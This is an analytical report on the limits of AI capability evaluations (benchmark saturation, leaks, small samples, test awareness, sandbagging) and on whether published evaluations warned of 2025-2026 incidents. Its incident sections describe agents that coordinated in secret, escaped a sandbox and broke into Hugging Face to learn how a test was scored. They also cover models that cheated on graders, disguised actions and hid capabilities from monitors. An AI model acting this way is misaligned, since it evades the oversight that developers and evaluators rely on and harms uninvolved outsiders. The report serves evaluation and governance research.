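Outside testers usually have less time than the developer. For its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. An evaluator that relies on the developer's information can spot bad reasoning, but its conclusions will probably be affected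 by any weakness in the developer's tests.

### Easy, leaked and faulty tests

A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve so much of it that it can no longer separate them or show where their abilities end. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. The model still misread some complicated instructions and made poor choices in an open-ended research task. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But METR relied partly on past trends and information from Anthropic, and said a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information.

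A saturated test can still warn of danger, but it can't rule danger out. Google's set of 12 hard hacking challenges is nearly saturated. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, so a slightly better model and a vastly better one could both score 12.

A benchmark leaks when its questions or answers get into a model's training data. In February 2026 OpenAI explained why it had stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems taken from public software projects. Every leading model it checked could reproduce details of some problems or their original solutions. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that its o3 model often failed and found 59.4% of them faulty, in many cases because the grader rejected correct programs. Leaks had raised scores and faulty graders had lowered them, so nobody could tell from a score alone whether it was too high or too low.

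Developers can prevent many leaks by keeping tests of dangerous skills secret. Outsiders then can't look for faulty questions, so a government would need a few trusted people who can inspect the tests.

### Small samples

Claude Mythos Preview completed the UK's simulated company attack in three of ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. With 12 successes in 40 attempts, the observed rate would be the same, but the interval would shrink to about 17% to 47%. The extra 30 attempts would make it much easier for an official to judge whether the model succeeds more than half the time, but they would not measure its success on other networks.

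Surveys have the same problem. For its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic asked staff how well its models could automate research. In a May review, METR (2026) found that the answers provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

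Even a unanimous small survey proves little. If Anthropic picked 16 employees at random and all of them said that a model couldn't do their job, the 95% upper bound on the share of all employees who would disagree would still be about 17%. The employees who disagree might work in the areas where the model is most useful.

### A written test and a laboratory

A precise score can still be a poor guide to the threat. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. The test measures how well questions are answered, so o3's higher score doesn't establish that a novice using it could outdo an expert in the laboratory.

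In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the internet-only group.

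The written test may therefore have exaggerated the danger, but the trial can't settle whether it did. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. The trial was slower and less precise than the written test, and it went out of date sooner. It took place in the summer of 2025, and when the results came out in 2026, companies already had better models.

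Tests of propensity may be even more sensitive to their design. Simple choices in an experiment can make different tests of an AI system's values give very different results, according to *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities by more than 100 conference participants. If a change in wording can make a model look well behaved, officials should want to see several versions of a test before they accept its result.

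### What a reader can check

Readers can look for these errors only if the developer describes its tests. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for benchmarks of chemical and biological skills. They consulted 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. They think the standard could easily extend to hacking and AI research. Its checklist has six parts, and each helps with a different kind of error.

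| Part of STREAM | What the developer should report | What a reader could find |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat, a sample question, and what score would rule the ability in or out | A test that stands poorly for the threat |
| Test construction and grading | The number of questions, and how people or programs graded them | Too few questions, or faulty grading |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, active safeguards and methods used | Weak elicitation |
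| Performance | Average or best scores, number of runs and margin of error | A difference that is only noise |
| Baseline | Who the human comparison group were and how they did | A flattering or meaningless comparison |
| Interpretation | What would prove the conclusion wrong, time allowed for analysis, and any disagreements | A conclusion that no result could have changed |

When OpenAI tested o3, it changed a published biology test from multiple choice to open questions, which made the test harder and more realistic. A reader who didn't know about the change might compare o3's score with older multiple-choice scores and think the model was weaker than it was. Some companies have also reported only the scores of models with safeguards switched on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be once somebody got around the safeguards.

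McCaslin and colleagues cite several reviews that found that model reports left out basic details of their methods. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their models, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers changed some of the questions between the two years, and the index covers much more than dangerous-capability tests, so it is only indirect evidence of how well companies would meet STREAM.

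STREAM measures how well a company describes a test, so a careful account of a weak test could get full marks, though readers would at least be able to see the weakness. If details would help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give them to an independent body, such as an AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. American state laws require only a summary of results, which could leave out nearly everything on STREAM's checklist.

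### Models that recognise a test

All of these errors can occur even if the model performs as well as it can. It has become harder to assume that it does, because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reports how well models could tell tests from real use across 1,000 transcripts. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit of its behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked that it might be in a test. By December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute had found that in 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being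 evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

These figures come from different tests, so they don't form a trend. A model may also consider whether it is being tested without reaching a conclusion, or recognise a test without writing that it has. Still, a developer can no longer assume that its newest model mistakes a test for real use.

Whether a model recognizes that it is being tested matters most for tests of propensity. A driver who slows down when he sees a police car shows that he can drive slowly, but not how fast he usually drives. On a test of ability, a model that knows it is being tested will still get an accurate score if it tries hard, so recognition makes these tests unreliable only if the model also has a reason to do badly.

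In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Apollo Research gave models a reason to underperform on an arithmetic test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99% to 34% when a high score would have had unwelcome consequences for the model. The result shows that a model far weaker than today's could underperform on purpose. It doesn't show how often models do so in ordinary tests, because the researchers had planted the information about those consequences.

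Closer monitoring is also becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, in some ways faster than the institute expected.

### When tests and incident records fail together

The skills an AI would need for a treacherous turn would also help it hide its capabilities. The model most likely to fail without warning is therefore also the most likely to get a falsely low score, so capability tests may be least reliable for the models that people who expect sudden failure most need to assess.

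The earlier example of a test that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones shows how much this matters. If 2% of models are dangerous, silence lowers the chance of danger to about 0.2%. Now suppose that half of the dangerous models hide their ability so well that they set off the alarm no more often than harmless ones:

P(danger given silence) = (0.01 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90) ÷ (0.01 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.90) ≈ 0.011

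A test that finds nothing now lowers the chance of danger only from 2% to 1.1%, and 90% of what remains comes from models that hide their capabilities. A clean incident record would not make up the difference, because the same hiding would keep these models from causing small accidents.

Capability reports are much more reliable as warnings of misuse than of a takeover by the AI itself, because misuse doesn't depend on the model deceiving its developer. For example, evaluators can measure in the usual way how well a model could help a terrorist start a pandemic, even though no smaller pandemic may come first.

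Hiding an ability may also be difficult. Reinforcement learning rewards high scores, so a model that deliberately did badly throughout training would tend to lose either the habit of doing so or the skill it was hiding. To escape notice, it would have to do well on the tasks its developer cared about and badly on a particular set of tests. If its programming kept improving while its hacking scores did not, that gap would be a reason to investigate.

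### Testing before models can hide

One answer to the risk that models hide their skills is to test them while they are still too weak to do so. If a series of weak models gives accurate scores, researchers can project the trend and raise an alert before a model can deceive them. Officials need this first alert most, and it comes from the models whose results they have most reason to trust.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and treats experience with earlier models as evidence that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in newer ones. The limitations it lists include that covert capabilities may be stronger, and models may recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes, and that abilities and propensities may change suddenly with scale.

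Early tests therefore provide much of the first warning that incidents fail to give, but they help officials much less afterwards. Once a government knows that models are close to a dangerous level of capability, it has to decide whether each new model has reached that level. By then, models may be able to hide their capabilities in tests, and the scores of earlier models that did not do so will be out of date.

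### Measures that don't need the model's help

Officials can also use measurements that a model can't easily influence, such as training compute and pretraining loss. A model's behavior in a test can't change how much compute was used to train it. To appear less skilled on pretraining loss, it would have to predict text badly, which pretraining corrects. Officials can use these measurements to recognize that a low test score is suspicious, but not to determine what the true score should be.

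Further training can reveal abilities that a model hides during an evaluation. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor and colleagues had one team prepare five models, some of which underperformed on purpose. A second team could not reliably identify them. Training on a single correct example of the task restored the full performance of every underperforming model. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so the second team couldn't use the improvement to tell which models had underperformed on purpose.

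That flaw is minor in a capability test, though it would be serious in a lie detector. Officials need to know how well the model can do the task, and a higher score after training shows this whether or not the model was hiding anything. The method restores more of the lost performance than any other discussed here, but it has two weaknesses. Researchers had deliberately created the underperforming models, which may be easier to correct than a model that learned the behaviour by itself. Testers also need a correct example, and they may not have one for a task that no person can do.

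### Letting outsiders in

Access for outside evaluators mainly protects against a developer that tests badly or describes its results selectively, and this access has improved. According to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*), Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk-assessment team in October. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, but it can still remove confidential evidence, as METR found in its study of research acceleration.

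In a progress report for its supporters, METR (2026) said that deeper access in an earlier project had let it bound risk without the caveats that previous projects needed. METR has an interest in showing that access works, but the claim is plausible because someone who can search internal records can check whether a model that fails a test succeeds at similar work for the company's engineers.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doubts that outsiders can do much yet by only checking what companies claim. She argues that the claims are too vague to prove or disprove, and that nobody can easily tell whether training has taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks without making them safer. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge the evidence and the public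 can judge the evaluators.

Giving outside evaluators access to a model helps reveal a hidden ability only if they can use that access for something the model can't foresee or control, such as retraining a copy or comparing the model's test results with its daily work. An evaluator who just reruns the same test will get the same falsely low score.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's assessments of the risk from misaligned models have become less reassuring. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from models deployed by summer 2025 to be "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 the company judged that the risk from its models was low as of 15 July.

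In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that rating. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

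Jurkovic and colleagues' review was lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, before METR had its new access, so they couldn't investigate further. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so even a careful reader of the public version would have been too reassured.

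METR had reached a similar conclusion in May about the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would automate research. It said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's rating of "very low" if it had seen only the company's evidence. It accepted the rating because its own tests indicated that the model wasn't capable enough, as did the absence of any public reports that the model had automated a key field.

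In both cases, therefore, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion without finding its evidence adequate, and gave inability as the main reason. Inability is a sensible basis for judging a model today, but a saturated test can't establish it. In June, METR couldn't use testing alone to put an upper bound on the software skills of Mythos 5, one of the main models in the August report. That doesn't mean the model could cause a catastrophe, but it leaves less direct evidence that it couldn't.

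### When inability runs out

Reassurance from inability has an expiry date because developers are trying to make their models more able. For a catastrophe caused by a misaligned model, the risk is roughly a product of three probabilities:

P(catastrophe) = P(capable) × P(attempts it, if capable) × P(safeguards fail, if it attempts it)

Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model is capable of a takeover. The risk of one can't exceed 2%, even if the model is certain to try and the safeguards are useless. If the chance is 60% for its successor, the limit rises to 60%, and only good evidence about whether the model would try and whether the safeguards would stop it can lower the estimate. METR found that evidence inadequate. Even if the company was equally careful with both models and the second is as well behaved as the first, a reader of the reports would have much less reason to believe that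 the second is safe.

The date can arrive quickly. Suppose a model's abilities on 15 July were a quarter of the dangerous level, measured on a scale where ability doubles every four months. Later models would reach that level in about eight months, or in four if ability doubled every two months. METR published its review on 20 October, more than three months after 15 July, and had already tested a newer model, Mythos 5.1, by then.

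A developer could include that calculation in its report by giving estimates of how far the model is from the dangerous level and how fast its models are improving, and an expiry date for the assessment based on both. Before that date, the developer would have to produce evidence that its alignment training or safeguards would hold if a model were capable of causing a catastrophe. Otherwise, officials should stop relying on the assessment when it expires, even if nothing has gone wrong.

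## Whether capability reports preceded the incidents of 2025 and 2026

The incidents of 2025 and 2026 allow a rough check on whether capability reports warn of harm in practice. For each case, the check needs the first published report that showed the ability or tendency involved, the first known event of that kind, the time between them, and what people did in the meantime.

A case counts as a hit if somebody had already published evidence of the ability or tendency behind the incident in the same developer's models, and as a miss if nobody had or the published evidence pointed the other way. No known harm has followed some alarms so far, and some cases lack the dates or evidence needed to judge them. Warnings that stayed inside a company don't count, because a government couldn't have used them, but they help explain why nobody prevented the harm. Lead times run from publication to the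 first known event because nobody can date when harm became possible, so the true lead times were probably shorter.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to turn the flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access and intended to keep them isolated from one another.

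*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks and that some tasks were impossible. Agents that got stuck found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, where they looked for information about the test and guessed that Hugging Face might have some. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and, according to OpenAI's technical report, downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from the unreleased model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

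Two METR researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. They already knew how to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. The scorer did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

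The investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact non-public information. The investigators couldn't run the main model themselves, and they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. At least 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained actions that an agent had disguised, although the examples they found were small tests.

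Even so, the public knew far more after the investigation than before it. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the main model as "pre-release" and said that the models were seeking the test's solutions. A week later it corrected its description, calling the main model an internal prototype never intended for release. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that the attack was much larger than people had believed. An official who relied on the first incident report would have been wrong about the motive and the scale for about five weeks.

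### Who knew, and when

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training leave messages for one another and reach the internet | One team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A security alert leads on-call staff to the hacking test | The on-call staff, who advise that the run can continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of a shared server | OpenAI's incident responders |
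| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes the tests, and agents reach the internet again | Apparently nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which stops the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public, but not whose model was responsible |
| 19–20 July | An alert starts an investigation, and OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
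| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement | The public |

OpenAI had three separate chances to stop the tests, the first about six weeks before the break-in, the second two weeks before and the third six days before. The team that saw the agents' messages in May had noticed the most important fact, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the messages or understand their significance. Responders closed the route they had found, and the agents found another within days.

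Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) publicly attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, the company had not determined which model powered it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its data. OpenAI took another three days to realise that its own agents were responsible.

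In July Arnold and Llerena asked whether OpenAI had seen anything similar before. OpenAI reported in August that it had, and that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. It also reported that its training records contained a useful leading indicator. During a training run that contributed to the main model, agents' attempts to probe systems outside their tasks and to communicate without permission had become more common. OpenAI measured both trends only after the break-in.

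OpenAI estimates that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because the company had improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour with hindsight. Before the break-in, it used such monitors on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests.

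The break-in changed OpenAI's behaviour much more than the earlier signals had. The company locked away the main model, paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to deploy, and began requiring monitoring of all training and tests in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI called the event a "warning shot", though Hugging Face bore part of the harm.

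### The tendency was already public

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, dated 19 May 2026, was the closest thing to a published forecast. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR assessed whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, though not to make it highly robust. It expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the coming months.

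The July agents don't fit the definition exactly, since OpenAI launched them itself. But METR had also found why agents might break the rules. On hard tasks, they routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the work or appear to finish it. METR knew of no agents outside artificial scenarios that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. Both findings match what Wijk and colleagues later saw at OpenAI.

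On 26 June, 15 days before the break-in, METR (2026) published its evaluation of Sol. The model had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its draft submissions to reveal the tests it would face. The cheating made the model's time horizon almost impossible to measure:

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon |
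|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures reliable. Scoring cheating as failure makes sense if the aim is to measure legitimate software work. But a model that breaks into the grading system has demonstrated a skill that matters to someone worried about hacking, and the lowest figure leaves that skill out.

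The warning that most resembled the break-in appeared on 9 July in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found that Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples in the institute's hacking tests. On one impossible task, Sol ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at the institute. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* adds that the model was trying to get into the institute's own test systems, and that the attempt could have worked if those systems had been less secure. Like the break-in, this near miss involved an impossible task, a persistent model and an outside service.

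Rising capability would not have predicted the cheating, because AISI found no clear relationship between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat. GPT-5.5 tried to cheat in 15% of samples, slightly more often than Sol. Officials could have foreseen the cheating only through tests of a model's propensity to cheat.

By the counting rule, the published evidence of this tendency is a hit, with a lead time of 53 days from METR's May report. But this result depends on which event is treated as the first. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes US guidance from October under which an agent's significant uninstructed actions count as a "control incident" if they compromise its operator's controls, even if no outsider is affected. The agents' internet access on 26 May would probably meet that definition, which would cut the lead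 time to a week. OpenAI also found that an agent in training had used somebody's exposed Hugging Face credentials on 13 May, six days before METR's report.

### The scale was not

In the system card, OpenAI said that Sol and a smaller version had been "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". Two days later, Sol agents were taking part in the attack on Hugging Face. In its technical report, OpenAI concluded that autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments".

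A careful evaluation of Sol alone could have been accurate and still left readers unprepared for what OpenAI's agents did together. The system card didn't cover the unreleased model, which did most of the work. The agents also shared discoveries and computing power across hundreds of separate runs, which gave them abilities that no single agent was likely to have.

Other results in the system card were less reassuring. Sol completed the UK's 32-step simulated company attack in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. The institute judged that Sol could attack at least small, poorly defended company networks once it was inside and instructed to do so. The security company Irregular found that Sol could discover previously unknown flaws in widely used software. At the preview in June, OpenAI had also warned that thresholds can't capture every way a model may be used or combined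 with other tools. But no published result showed that a large group of agents would organise its own attack on an uninvolved company.

Tests of one agent at a time could also have underestimated how readily agents would join an attack. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the agents already active on the message board quickly joined the attack once it gained momentum. In OpenAI's account, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few agents refused and left. An evaluator who gave an isolated agent the same choice might have recorded the hesitation but not the effect of pressure from other agents.

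METR also drew a conclusion in June that looks weaker now. It found Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because a company that could detect and report cheating would probably detect worse tendencies too. It also listed extensive monitoring of internal deployments among OpenAI's good practices. On the day METR published this, agents took administrator control of a shared OpenAI server during a test that the company's reasoning monitors did not cover. The argument still has some force, since the July agents discussed their rule-breaking openly in their written reasoning. But an outside evaluator can see that a company has a good monitor without knowing where the company isn't using it. METR said that a traditional pre-release evaluation couldn't establish whether models were learning to evade monitoring.

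### A model with no release date

Reports due at a model's release would not have warned of the break-in in time. OpenAI published Sol's system card two days before the break-in, after the July round of tests had begun. OpenAI never planned to release the other model, which was mainly responsible, so no report on it would have been due. METR's May report came much earlier because METR had assessed the companies' internal models over a fixed period instead of waiting for a release.

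Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access* reported that OpenAI limited the June preview of Sol to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. This may have reduced the risk from customers, but it didn't prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents responsible were running inside OpenAI.

The harm also came from measuring danger. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test could drop more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. It had left these out to see what the models could do without them. The tests that reveal the most about hacking can therefore be among the riskiest to run, and more frequent testing would create more opportunities for an escape unless containment also improved.

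The break-in is strong evidence that officials need information before release, but weaker evidence for the central argument about sudden failure, because smaller events had come first. Agents had flooded RubyGems with packages in May, knocked out one of OpenAI's own servers and set off an alert at a British government institute. A good system for reporting near misses could have given as much warning as the capability reports did.

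### The 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September. It estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a handful of important decisions.

Anthropic's capability reports had given no warning about hacking. Anthropic tested its models' hacking skill, but its safety framework at the time set no formal threshold for it, so no score could have triggered stronger protections. Gemini 2.5 Pro had triggered Google's alert for hacking by June 2025, about three months before Anthropic detected the campaign. An official following the whole industry could have taken that as a general warning, but it doesn't count under the rule used here because it concerned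 another developer's model.

An incident report gave a more specific warning. In August 2025 Anthropic described how a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money from them. The company banned the accounts involved and improved its detection. The espionage campaign was a larger and more automated version of a harm that had already happened. Incident reports should work best in such cases, but this one came out only a few weeks before Anthropic detected the campaign, and perhaps after the attackers had begun preparing it.

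### Visa applications and a false police tip

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that models had taken several unintended actions during testing. In the best-known case, as Hoefer describes it, Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to submit 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised.

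In another case, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the roughly two-month delay.

METR's May report had described agents' general tendency to overreach on tasks that were hard for them, and the visa case looks like a mild example. But Hoefer dates the first applications only to May, so they may have come before or after the report. The July tip and the August applications came later, but counting them as hits would apply the rule too loosely. METR had warned about agents that break rules to finish a task, while the model with the visa form may have failed to recognize that the form was real, or disregarded that fact. These cases therefore belong with those that can't be judged.

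Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), an opinion piece by a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, says that an Anthropic agent tried to plant malicious code in open-source software in the weeks before 25 August. The agent reportedly used false identities to persuade a person to run the code. The piece doesn't give an exact date or enough detail to compare the behaviour with earlier tests.

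### Two alarms and no catastrophe

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, the clearest case of a developer acting on a capability result. According to Claw Times, the model could find thousands of unknown software flaws by itself, and Anthropic briefed senior members of the Trump administration on its abilities. The restriction gave Anthropic's partners time to repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. No mass harm from the model is known.

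Later events suggest that Anthropic was right about the ability. Three months after the decision, OpenAI agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's Sol model had a higher success rate than Mythos Preview in the UK's simulated attack. If the rule allowed warnings about a competitor's model, the Mythos results would bring the miss on the scale of the Hugging Face attack closer to a hit. They still wouldn't have shown that the agents would act without instructions.

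Developers also warned about biological weapons in 2025. Anthropic activated stronger safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May, and OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT Agent in July. Both acted as a precaution, since Anthropic had not established that its model had crossed the capability threshold for those safeguards, and OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that its model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. About a year and a half later, no known mass harm has followed.

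The capability that those safeguards restrict has kept rising. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested versions of Sol without the usual content filters. Their best score on the Virology Capabilities Test was 53.5%, up from o3's 43.8% in 2025. SecureBio concluded that Sol could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience, but had important weaknesses in judgement. OpenAI still treats the model as "High" capability in biology, the level at which its framework requires stronger safeguards.

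### The lead times

The Hugging Face break-in has two rows because published reports had shown the tendency but not the scale.

| Case | First published sign | First known event | Lead time | Done in between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: tendency to break rules | METR's risk report, 19 May 2026 | 11 July 2026 | 53 days, or a week if the May internet access counts | OpenAI closed one route and resumed testing | Hit |
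| Hugging Face: large attack on a defended company | None for the main model; reassuring for Sol | 11 July 2026 | None | Limited preview of Sol, which did not affect internal tests | Miss |
| Espionage with Claude | No alarm from Anthropic's tests; Google's alert for its own model by June 2025 | Detected mid-September 2025 | None from the developer | Anthropic banned accounts in an earlier extortion case | Miss |
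| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | No mass harm known | About eight months so far | Anthropic restricted access | Alarm, no known harm |
| Biological safeguards | May and July 2025 | No mass harm known | 16 to 18 months so far | Developers switched on safeguards | Alarm, no known harm |
| Visa applications and police tip | Perhaps METR's risk report, 19 May 2026 | May 2026 | Unknown | Nothing known until the autumn | Can't be judged |
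| Malicious code in open-source software | Unknown | Summer 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Can't be judged |

### What so few cases can show

The table contains one hit and two misses. Even if these were three independent cases picked at random, the 95% confidence interval for the true hit rate would run from about 1% to 91%. But two of them describe the same event, and all three are included because they were famous or well documented, so the table can't be used to estimate a hit rate.

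After an incident, it is too easy to find an earlier warning that seems to fit. The GPT-5.6 system card has dozens of results, and METR and the UK institute publish many more. Suppose the reports on a model contain 40 warnings, each with an independent 5% chance of resembling the next incident. The probability that at least one does is then 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. The former CISA head similarly says that ambiguous warnings before the September 11 attacks, the Challenger explosion and the Fukushima meltdown looked unmistakable afterwards. A fairer test would require evaluators to state in advance which kind of incident each result makes more likely, and by when.

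The table omits undetected incidents. GovAI notes that the public has learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, hacked companies and government evaluators. A developer that monitored its agents badly could therefore have more incidents than its competitors but fewer rows in the table. The table also omits the many models that raised no alarm and did no harm, so it can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate.

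The Hugging Face break-in, though only a single case, shows that a model can harm outsiders before its developer releases it. It also shows that evidence of a dangerous tendency can be public for weeks without anyone acting on it in time. None of the incidents here shows what would happen in a sudden failure, because all of them fell far short of a catastrophe and the larger ones had smaller precursors.

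### False alarm or successful warning?

If nothing happens after an alarm, the danger may never have existed, or the response may have prevented it. For biological weapons, waiting does little to separate these explanations, because attacks are rare even when people have the means. Take an invented example in which there is a 50% chance that a model could really help amateurs make a weapon. If it could, and safeguards were on, the chance of a mass attack within 18 months would be 2%. If it couldn't, the chance would be zero. After 18 quiet months, the probability that the alarm was correct is:

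0.50 × 0.98 ÷ (0.50 × 0.98 + 0.50 × 1) ≈ 0.495

The probability that the danger was real has barely moved. Even if there had been no safeguards and a real danger had carried a 20% chance of an attack, the absence of an attack would have lowered that probability only to about 44%. Some people call the 2025 safeguards an overreaction and others credit them with saving lives, but the absence of attacks doesn't show that either group is right.

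The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit to novices, which is weak evidence that the first warnings about biological risk were premature. SecureBio's results for Sol concern a much stronger model, so a warning that was premature in 2025 could be correct about a model in 2026.

Comparing models with and without safeguards would also help. If a developer published the weights of an equally capable model, anyone could remove its safeguards. If several years then passed without an attack, that would suggest that something other than safeguards was preventing attacks, such as the difficulty of laboratory work or a shortage of people who wanted to try. Publishing such a model just to find out would be reckless, but someone may publish one anyway.

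Counts of blocked requests don't reliably show how many attackers were stopped. OpenAI says that its hacking safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. But it set them cautiously and expects them to hinder some harmless users, so the increase doesn't mean that it stopped ten times as many attackers. Investigators would learn more by sampling the blocked accounts and checking how many had a real target, how far they had got, and whether they later succeeded with another company's model.

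## Combining capability reports with incident reports

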